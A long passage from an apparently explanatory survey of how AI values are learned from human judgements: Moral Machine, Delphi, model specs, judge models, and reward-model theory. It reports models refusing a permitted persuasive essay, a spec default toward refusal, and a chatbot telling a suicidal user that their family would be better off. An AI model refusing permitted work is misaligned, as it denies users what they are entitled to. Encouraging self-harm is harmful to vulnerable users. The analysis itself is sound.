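If the same 100 people can also say that the car should treat men and women equally, about 98 of them will. At most two want the car to favour women, so at least 86 of the 88 choices for the woman came from people who would rather not have chosen by sex. If everyone who preferred equal treatment had chosen at random, the forced choice would have come out close to even. Instead, most of them chose the woman, perhaps because of the old convention of women and children first. The forced choice shows which way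 they leaned, but not that they would have preferred equal treatment.

These people do not necessarily contradict themselves. They chose who should die in one crash when they answered the first question, and a rule when they answered the second. Under a rule that ignores sex, that choice depends on other considerations, such as whether the car can stay in its lane. Someone can favour such a rule and still admit that they would save the woman if nothing else distinguished the two. The fault here lies mostly in treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

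Bigman and Gray illustrate the point with race, which the website left out. If users had had to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, add that omitting race was itself a moral decision by the researchers. The omission makes the survey a less accurate record of people's biases, and the biases that remain in the data still haven't been shown to meet any moral standard.

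### Turning the answers into a decision procedure

Some of the website's creators helped build a four-step system that could choose for the car. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. The system would act only when there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

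1. Collect choices. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, about 14 on average.
2. Learn each voter's weights. An outcome has 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The system gives the voter a weight w for each feature x and adds up the results: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃. It picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry but based on the bell curve.
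3. Average the weights of all the voters, which produces a single model.
4. Choose the outcome that the averaged model scores highest.

The researchers proved that a wide range of voting rules would accept the winner in the last step if they were applied to the preferences that the averaged model describes. A vote among the original people can have a different winner. Suppose a car can spare either two jaywalkers or one person crossing legally. Three voters each give a weight of 1 to every life, but two of them give a weight of 0.5 to obeying the law and the third gives it 4. The first two score the jaywalkers at 2 and the lawful pedestrian at 1.5, while the third scores them at 2 and 5. The average weight for obeying the law is about 1.7, so the averaged model scores the lawful pedestrian at about 2.7 and spares that person, although two of the three voters would have spared the jaywalkers.

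Such cases were rare in the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the averaged model made the same choice as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This comparison between models does not show that the individual models were right about the voters, and 14 answers are few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only 10 features, the system needed 30 comparisons per voter to find the right winner 84% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect most of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging may well cancel random errors, but it will not cancel the effect of most people breaking a tie in the same direction.

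The method has worked better on a smaller scale. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work well. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and models built from their answers predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) raises a more basic objection, which better data would not answer. It argues that the website began as a description of people's preferences, and that using it to judge a car's decisions treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Kim and colleagues make the same objection and call this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving what ought to be from what is. Noothigattu and colleagues claim less than these critics suggest. They argue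 that society's opinion is a reasonable substitute for the true principles, because philosophers have not agreed on those and a car still has to do something. Their argument is about who should decide when nobody knows the answer, and it is stronger if the survey records what people think cars should do. The gap between the website's forced choices and people's stated views on status suggests that the survey did not always record those views.

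### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how the averaging step treats people with unusual views. They modelled a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and asked how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. A minority of 30% wins fewer than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups disagree on more dilemmas. By their formulas, it wins about 26% if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, 21% if they disagree on two thirds, and 13% if they disagree on five sixths.

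Averaging cancels opposing weights. If one group gives youth a large positive weight and the other gives it a large negative one, the average takes the larger group's sign, and the model no longer reflects the smaller group's view.

The results are worse if people answer strategically. A member of the majority who knows that the minority will pull the average one way can exaggerate in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose answers that bring the average back to exactly what it wants. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

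The proof assumes that people report their weights directly and know how large the groups are, both of which are unlikely for visitors to an online game. The result would matter more if a government announced that the answers would control real cars. Averaging is still better for the minority than a simple majority vote on each dilemma, which would give them nothing even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues consider other rules. Taking the median of each weight removes the reward for exaggeration, but the majority then wins every time. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size and gives no one a reason to lie, but few people would accept a lottery for decisions about who lives. The researchers conclude that a better formula cannot replace discussion among people whose values conflict.

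### Delphi and its bank of moral judgements

While driverless cars face a narrow set of choices, Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a verdict on any action a user typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi's public website had received more than four million queries.

Delphi started as a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions. The researchers compiled 1.7 million crowdworker judgements from existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, then trained the model on it. About 1.5 million of these judgements came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations. Other datasets covered short moral stories, social prejudice and clear-cut ethical cases. On judgements left out of its training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time.

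Small changes in a query could change Delphi's verdict, often for good reason. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Other changes in verdict are harder to defend. The Nautilus article *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues admit that the system has pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

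Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the problems begin with the data. Much of it came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The crowdworkers saw short descriptions with little context, and many of the judgements are not about morality. Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is advice about health. According to its output, you shouldn't drink coffee if you are pregnant or if you are Mormon, which mixes medicine with religious law.

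They also object to learning ethics from a poll. Moral views develop through argument and dissent, so an average of opinions at one moment leaves out the process that could correct those opinions. Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of how people judge, not of what is right. But *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, argued that a system that gives moral judgements cannot avoid reinforcing norms. The wording of Delphi's answers supports the critics. A user who asks about killing a bear reads "It's wrong", which means something different from "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong."

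The researchers responded at length in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, mostly educated and white, and say they do not necessarily endorse those judgements. They defend learning from examples, arguing that it leaves less room for their own values than writing rules would, and that rules conflict in practice. For example, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings.

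Jiang and colleagues take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct prejudiced judgements, and that judgements should in turn correct the principles. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi only finds patterns in people's judgements, and they recommend combining it with rules imposed from above.

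### Errors in the model and errors in the judgements

Delphi's failures have at least three sources. One is the model itself, which probably accounts for the verdicts on robots and cyborgs. Few crowdworkers can have judged either case, so the model had to guess from word associations. Its 92.8% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it handles such questions, because that figure was measured on situations like those in the training data, while visitors to the website could ask about anything.

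The ambiguity of the question put to the crowdworkers explains the soy milk result, since "bad" can mean immoral, unhealthy or unwise. A model trained on their answers will reproduce this confusion even if it learns them without error. Talat and colleagues point out that "should I do my homework?" has different answers depending on whether it refers to your wishes, your goals or the rules.

Prejudice can come from the judgements themselves. If most crowdworkers share a bias, a model that predicts their judgements perfectly will share it, and its biased answers will be scored as correct. Jiang and colleagues name this as the main limit of learning from the crowd. The same problem affects more recent tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether the models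 match human judgements.

Agreement with the crowd is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that most of the judgements are about matters on which people hardly differ. The older model GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers included some examples in its instructions. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low scores of ordinary language models to a lack of moral sense, but GPT-3 can hardly have acquired one from a few examples, and more likely learned what kind of answer was expected.

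## Written principles and the conflicts found in them

Developers can write values down in a model specification instead of inferring them from people's judgments. A written principle gives the reason for a preference, which a choice alone doesn't show. Someone who prefers the reply "See a doctor" to "Take an aspirin" may care about caution, accuracy or respect for experts. Without knowing which, a developer can't tell how the same person would judge a differently worded reply.

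OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a public text lets users tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a bug or a decision, and lets them dispute the decision. OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make the document unnecessary, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. It also reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they have written a trade-off down precisely.

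### How principles enter training

In Constitutional AI, the developer writes each principle as an instruction to a judge model, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle from the list for each comparison and ignores the rest. Every principle comes up many times during training, but the judge never has to decide which of two principles matters more.

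An idea gets more weight against the other principles in the list when the drafters repeat it, whether for emphasis or by accident. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles settles which of two answers is better. They took pairs of answers from two safety preference datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared them by 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". GPT-4o judged each principle separately, deciding which answer fitted it better or that neither did.

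Suppose there are only three principles, "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "refer to experts", and someone with a headache asks what to do.

- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers the person to an expert.
- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. "See a doctor" beats "I don't know".
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, as with "See a doctor" and "Go and see a doctor".

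The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, partly because of the choice of list. Huang and colleagues wrote the 21 principles to start a public discussion, not to serve as a single consistent code, and deliberately included a range of perspectives. One is that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another is that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive.

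Redrafting the principles might not help much, however. Buyl and colleagues expect that more specific principles would conflict less but leave more pairs undecided, and that adding principles to cover those pairs would bring back some of the conflict.

Annotators rejected the answer favoured by consensus in 28.9% of consensus cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, even though these cases should be easy to judge. The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on one principle while the other twenty favour neither answer, and an annotator may reasonably care about something that isn't on the list.

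The result also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which answer was better, it disagreed with the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that its judgments were consistent with each other. Two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed with the consensus in 16% and 9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset. These rates are well below the human rate, so the consensus probably reflected more than GPT-4o's own biases, unless language models share the same biases. The human rate is unsurprising given how often Anthropic's annotators disagreed with the company's own researchers.

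Buyl and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to give each principle a priority based on how often the annotators sided with it when it conflicted with another. There was no principle that the annotators favored in every conflict, but in Anthropic's dataset the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were among the lowest, as one would expect in data collected to make a model harmless.

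This does not show that any annotator's priorities shifted, because the researchers treated all the annotators of a dataset as one person. Even someone with fixed priorities could favor a principle in some conflicts and not in others, because the same amount of help might outweigh a slight insult but not a vicious one.

Reward models that the researchers trained on these choices learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, reversing the order of 14–21% of pairs of principles. Language models trained against those reward models reversed 44–71%. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass people's priorities on to the final model. But one of the language models, a small Llama, may simply have been bad at comparing answers. Even before this training, it went against the consensus in 66% of cases in Anthropic's dataset, which is worse than chance.

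### Forcing models to choose between values

An existing dataset may not include the cases where principles conflict most sharply, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had identified in Claude's conversations and, for each pair, asked the models for a user request that sets the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%.

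The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half of the models score 6 and half score 3. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in over 70,000.

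Models from Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree because the companies want different behaviour, so their disagreement isn't evidence of a flaw in either company's principles. But five of the models came from OpenAI and had the same specification. Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the full Model Spec and decided whether each of the five models' answers complied with it. A majority of judges found all five answers non-compliant 9.7% of the time in the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

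The researchers reason that if the rules are clear, at least one of five very different answers should be acceptable, so when all five fail, the rules are probably at fault. This is plausible, but "faulted" here covers answers the judges called ambiguous as well as those they called non-compliant. The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so the figures do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. OpenAI has since retired all five models from ChatGPT.

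The figure also depends heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five answers fail in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios instead of 9.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48% of the answers, and the other two judges faulted about 36%. Agreement among the three judges, corrected for chance, was moderate (kappa = 0.42). Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the specification, not from oversights.

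### Contradictions, gaps and mistakes

One contradiction appears when a user asks for information that could help legitimate research but also help someone do harm. Providing it may breach the safety rules, but refusing breaches the principle "assume best intentions". Zhang and colleagues call this a logical inconsistency because no answer is sure to satisfy both.

In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) included a rule for such cases. Models should default to inaction when two principles at the highest level conflict, which favours refusing. The larger problem is that the safety section did not list the risks in these scenarios, so it was unclear whether the safety rules applied at all. A longer list would fix this gap, but the tension between trusting people and protecting others from the few who abuse that trust would remain, because most people value both.

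OpenAI's principles also leave unclear whether the duty to be accurate covers omissions. Two judges disagreed about this after a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change and the model supplied one. o3 considered the response acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered it a breach because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. OpenAI could settle the question in one sentence, though some people would dislike the answer.

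In other cases the models may be at fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a Model Spec example in which the correct response to a request for a tobacco company's business plan is to write it without moralising. The comparison is weak because the essay, unlike a business plan, could hardly be accurate. But if OpenAI did intend its models to write such essays, the refusals are training errors and the principle is not at fault. The company acknowledges that training sometimes lags behind changes to the Model Spec and can teach behaviour that contradicts it.

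Faults in the drafting, the training and people's values call for different evidence. If judges agree once the text is made clearer, the drafting was at fault. If the model departs from a text that is already clear, the training was at fault. There is a contradiction in people's values only if they understand a clear text and still want two things when no single answer can provide both.

### One rule or fifty-seven

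Judge models may also apply the same rule differently depending on whether other rules accompany it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using a simplified, 57-rule version of the Model Spec. Six judge models evaluated 500 conversations, once with all the rules together and once with each rule on its own.

In one conversation, a parent asked an AI system whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The system replied that it was generally considered safe and that the parent could try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply as a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged no violations when given all 57 rules.

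The researchers count "yes, this is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation if

verdict on the full set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule,

since breaking one rule means breaking the set. With two rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57, they were inconsistent on 40–80%.

Part of this growth may occur simply because more rules create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one judge reads one rule at a time and has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, while another reads the whole set and has no false alarms. They would disagree about 4% of the time with two rules and 68% of the time with 57.

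The researchers ruled out mistakes in combining the verdicts on individual rules into an overall verdict. When a judge had to give a verdict on every rule first, its overall verdict almost always followed from them. The difference came from how the judges read the individual rules, which they nearly always applied more leniently within the set than alone. All six judges were less likely to find a breach of the rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

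Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so the strict reading isn't necessarily the right one, but some of the lenient readings are hard to defend. In one example on their project page, a user asked an AI system whether their family would be better off if the user died, and the system said yes. When the judge model, Olmo-3-32B, was given only the rule against encouraging self-harm, it flagged a breach. When given all 57 rules, it described the reply as cautious and "likely okay".

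Lawyers also read a rule together with the rules around it. Liao and colleagues cite an established principle of legal interpretation that a text "must be construed as a whole". A lenient reading could be legitimate if another rule justified an exception, but the judge that excused the reply about self-harm did not cite one. Developers who reward a model for each rule separately assume that a judge would reach the same verdict when considering all the rules together, but these results contradict that assumption.

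The researchers tried to fix both the judges and the rules. Requiring a verdict on each rule helped three judges and made two worse. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. The researchers also had a language model redraft the rules without changing the judge. The two best redrafts ranked the rules explicitly and added exemptions. These redrafts made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of the conversations where it had been inconsistent, but inconsistent on 4% of those where it had been consistent. Since both approaches helped, the researchers attribute the inconsistency to a mixture of poor reasoning and poor drafting, neither of which shows a contradiction in anyone's values.

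### Principles written by the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked the public what the principles should be. Huang and colleagues describe an exercise, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, in which 1,002 American adults proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements submitted, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training on principles could not meet. They then used software to sort the participants by their votes, which produced two opinion groups.

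To choose statements for the constitution, they multiplied the shares of each group that agreed:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), even though about two thirds of people support it when the groups are equal in size. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it.

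The method protects a minority from having a majority's principle imposed on it. It also spared the organisers from having to reconcile contradictory proposals, because if one group wanted a rule and the other wanted its opposite, the constitution included neither. Votes on most statements were lopsided, which suggests that people broadly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. But a list of only the principles both groups accept makes the public look more united than it is, and gives no guidance on the matters where the groups disagreed.

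Principles that people agree on can still conflict. The public constitution contains one principle for choosing the "most friendly" response and another for choosing the one that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". It would be hard to follow both when giving someone feedback on a bad novel. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they never had to choose between the two.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four answers to each of at least five requests on which people might reasonably differ. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

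OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed amendments, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It used only the preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. The company admits that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could approve of erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Rankings of individual answers also cannot show whether people would accept the wider consequences of a permissive rule, such as mass political persuasion.

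Each exercise therefore found much agreement on separate questions but didn't cover the trade-offs between them. The results are evidence that people share many values, but they can't show whether those values are compatible.

### How the current Model Spec handles conflict

OpenAI no longer relies on broad aims to settle conflicts. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its overall goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" where they might conflict, and instead gave every rule and instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the order introduced in September 2025, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline.

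When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because users cannot override the safety rule. But it should agree to insult a user who asks for this for fun, since the policy against abuse is a default that users can change. This ranking cannot resolve conflicts between principles with the same authority.

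OpenAI has written specific rulings for some of those conflicts. For example, "be warm" can conflict with "do not lie" when a user hopes for praise, so OpenAI tells the model to be polite but not to tell white lies that would amount to flattery against the user's interests. For other conflicts, OpenAI lists considerations to balance. A model working on a user's behalf, for instance, should avoid irreversible actions but also finish the task quickly.

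Judge models won't necessarily apply an explicit ranking. Liao and colleagues removed OpenAI's levels of authority for their main experiment and report that their findings held when they restored the levels.

### Weighing values in law and ethics

Principles can conflict without being incoherent. Buyl and colleagues borrow a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has a weight that a judge must balance against that of other principles. European law, for example, bans torture absolutely but lets public safety limit freedom of expression. A legal system can consistently protect both free expression and public safety, even though the two often conflict.

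Someone who values honesty and kindness, and gives honesty twice the weight, can rank every possible reply in one consistent order. Coherence requires only that their final judgments be consistent, so honesty and kindness can still favor different replies.

People would be incoherent if they put honesty first in one case and kindness first in another with no relevant difference between the two. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly demanded that courts treat like cases alike. None of the studies of written principles tests individual people for this kind of consistency. To do so, researchers would need to ask each person repeated questions, as in the kidney studies, and state the conflicting principles each time.

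In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that no list of principles could remove the need for judgement. However clear a principle is, someone still has to decide which facts of a case matter and how far the principle extends. On this view, a developer should make these judgements open to review, for instance by having annotators or models record why one principle overrode another, rather than aim for a list without conflicts.

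AI training has much weaker safeguards than a court. Judges publish their reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and precedents develop slowly enough for others to correct them. An annotator usually leaves only a label, and the trained model can repeat that judgement in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues compare the process to a kangaroo court. The comparison is harsh on annotators, because a kangaroo court ignores its rules and they had none to follow, but it is a fair criticism of developers who give them so little guidance.

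OpenAI also compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle questions its drafters did not foresee. The spec's worked examples serve as that case law, although OpenAI both writes the constitution and decides the cases.

Once developers accept that principles need weighing, they can no longer describe a set of values with a list of principles alone. Two companies could publish the same list and build models that behave differently. When Buyl and colleagues applied their 21 principles to three commercial models, DeepSeek-V3 gave "be helpful" a higher priority than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

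## What theory says can be learned from inconsistent choices

Developers usually turn people's values, whether expressed as choices or as written principles, into a score and train a model to produce high-scoring answers. Several mathematical results describe what such a score can and cannot capture when the choices behind it are inconsistent, either because annotators disagree or because one person makes mistakes.

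### Money pumps

A system that searches for the best option needs preferences without cycles, because in a cycle every option is worse than some other. Anyone who trades with a system whose preferences form a cycle can also take its money. One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment always chose the safer of two bets, but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 500 or more. If an AI agent traded for someone with these preferences and valued the bets at exactly 400 and 500 points, it would swap the riskier bet for the safer one, sell that for 400 points, and buy the riskier one back for 500. It would then hold the bet it started with and have 100 fewer points.

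1. The agent swaps the riskier bet for the safer one, which the person prefers.
2. It sells the safer bet for 400 points.
3. It buys the riskier bet back for 500 points.

The agent now holds the same bet as before and has 100 fewer points. After ten rounds it has lost 1,000 points, though every trade followed a preference the person had expressed. Philosophers call this a money pump. A person would probably notice after a round or two, but a program that only looks up preferences would keep trading.

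The argument works against cycles, but people often wrongly apply it to any departure from a complete and fixed ranking. Someone may be unable to rank a teaching job against a nursing job, even after the teaching job's pay rises by €500. If they swap freely between jobs they cannot rank, they might trade the better-paid teaching job for the nursing job, then trade the nursing job for the teaching job at its original pay, and lose €500. They can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. This rule makes their choices depend on remembering what they gave up, but it doesn't require them to rank teaching against nursing. An annotator who cannot say which of two answers is better is therefore not being irrational.

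Preferences that depend on context can also be safe from exploitation. A polite guest might take a biscuit from a plate of three but leave the last one. These choices conflict if an observer records them as "biscuit" and "no biscuit", but nobody can exploit the guest, because the guest sees taking the last biscuit as a different act. But any behaviour becomes consistent if the observer describes the options in enough detail. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in context should count, presumably including politeness but excluding an answer's position on the screen.

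### Three annotators in a cycle

Three annotators can produce the same Condorcet cycle as the friends choosing between curry, pizza and sushi, for example if one ranks three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and another C > A > B.

| Pair | A > B > C votes for | B > C > A votes for | C > A > B votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
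| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

A reward model fitted to these nine votes with the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same score. In the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and each answer won three of its six comparisons. Equal scores match these totals by predicting an even split on every pair, although the actual votes on each pair split two to one.

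Equal scores fit the annotators' choices best overall. To predict that two thirds of annotators prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the model would have to score A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would then predict that 80% prefer A to C, when only a third do. The reward model therefore gives the same scores for three people with firm, conflicting views as it would for three people with no preference.

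In practice, random variation in training would break the tie by giving one answer a slightly higher score, and the language model would then favour that answer for no good reason, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Even a tiny gap can matter. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises. If A scores 0.1 above B, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 2.7 when β is 10, and by about 150 when β is 50.

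### When a reward model must fail

A different formula would not solve the problem. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers a very easy test for reward models, which is to score the majority's preferred answer higher in each pair, by any margin. The paper proves that, when no vote is tied, a reward model can pass this test if and only if the majority's preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

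No reward model can match majority preferences that form a cycle, because scores cannot form one. If there is no cycle, a developer can rank the answers from worst to best and number them in that order. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward model exists, and standard training may not find it.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely cycles are. If at least three annotators each rank n answers,

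P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

If three annotators each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations (5.6%). Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of avoiding a cycle is at most 0.944¹⁰, or about 56%. With 150 answers, it is at most 6%.

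The result depends on assumptions about how people rank answers. Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict, consistent ranking of all the answers. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with heavier answers more likely to be drawn early. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no answer can be far worse than the rest. That limit is doubtful for language models, since most possible strings of text are gibberish that everyone would rank last.

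The general version also gives all annotators the same weights. The chance that an annotator ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. If enough people ranked a fixed set of answers, the majority would almost always prefer the answer with the larger weight in each pair, so cycles would disappear unless some weights were equal. The theorem instead fixes the number of annotators and lets the number of answers grow. It shows that small panels will produce cycles by chance when they rank many answers, which is weaker than showing that the public's preferences are cyclic.

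### Answering by lottery

Google DeepMind introduced one proposed remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, which does not assign each answer a single score. The developer trains one model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trains a language model to produce answers that beat a rival's under those predictions. The rival is often a version of the same language model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no rival could win more than half the time. In the simplest setting, this is the same as a maximal lottery, a voting method from the 1960s that assigns each option a probability of being chosen.

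With the three annotators above, a model that always gives answer A loses two to one to a rival that always gives C. A model that always gives B, or always gives C, can be beaten in the same way. But a model that gives each answer a third of the time cannot lose on average. Against a rival that always gives C, it wins half the votes when it also gives C, two thirds when it gives B and one third when it gives A, for an average of one half.

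The probabilities are not always equal. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks C 60% of the time, and A and B 20% each. C gets the highest probability because it is the only answer that beats A. A Bradley–Terry fit would put A first, since A wins the largest share of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but their theorem limits this. The lottery mixes answers only if no single answer beats every other by a majority. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always picks that answer, and the other 49% never get theirs. If three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, the lottery always picks the fourth. Liu and colleagues prove that such an answer becomes rare as the number of answers grows, but the proof relies on the same doubtful assumptions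 about weights.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an even lottery among the options reflects a divided group better than an arbitrary winner does. That seems right for matters of taste, such as which of three poems to show. It is less appealing if the options are different policies on medical advice, because chance would decide how the model treated each user.

More generally, though, Halpern and colleagues report that no other method can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average satisfaction than this one when each annotator makes only one comparison. When people's choices closely follow their satisfaction, the worst case for an ordinary reward model is at least about twice as bad.

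### What pooled choices add up to

Pooling annotators' choices can produce surprising results even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

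Suppose three people rank three answers A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. Three of the five prefer A to both B and C, and all five prefer B to C. Each answer is in ten comparisons, of which A wins six, B wins seven and C wins two, so the reward model puts B first. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would have matched every majority, but standard training doesn't produce them.

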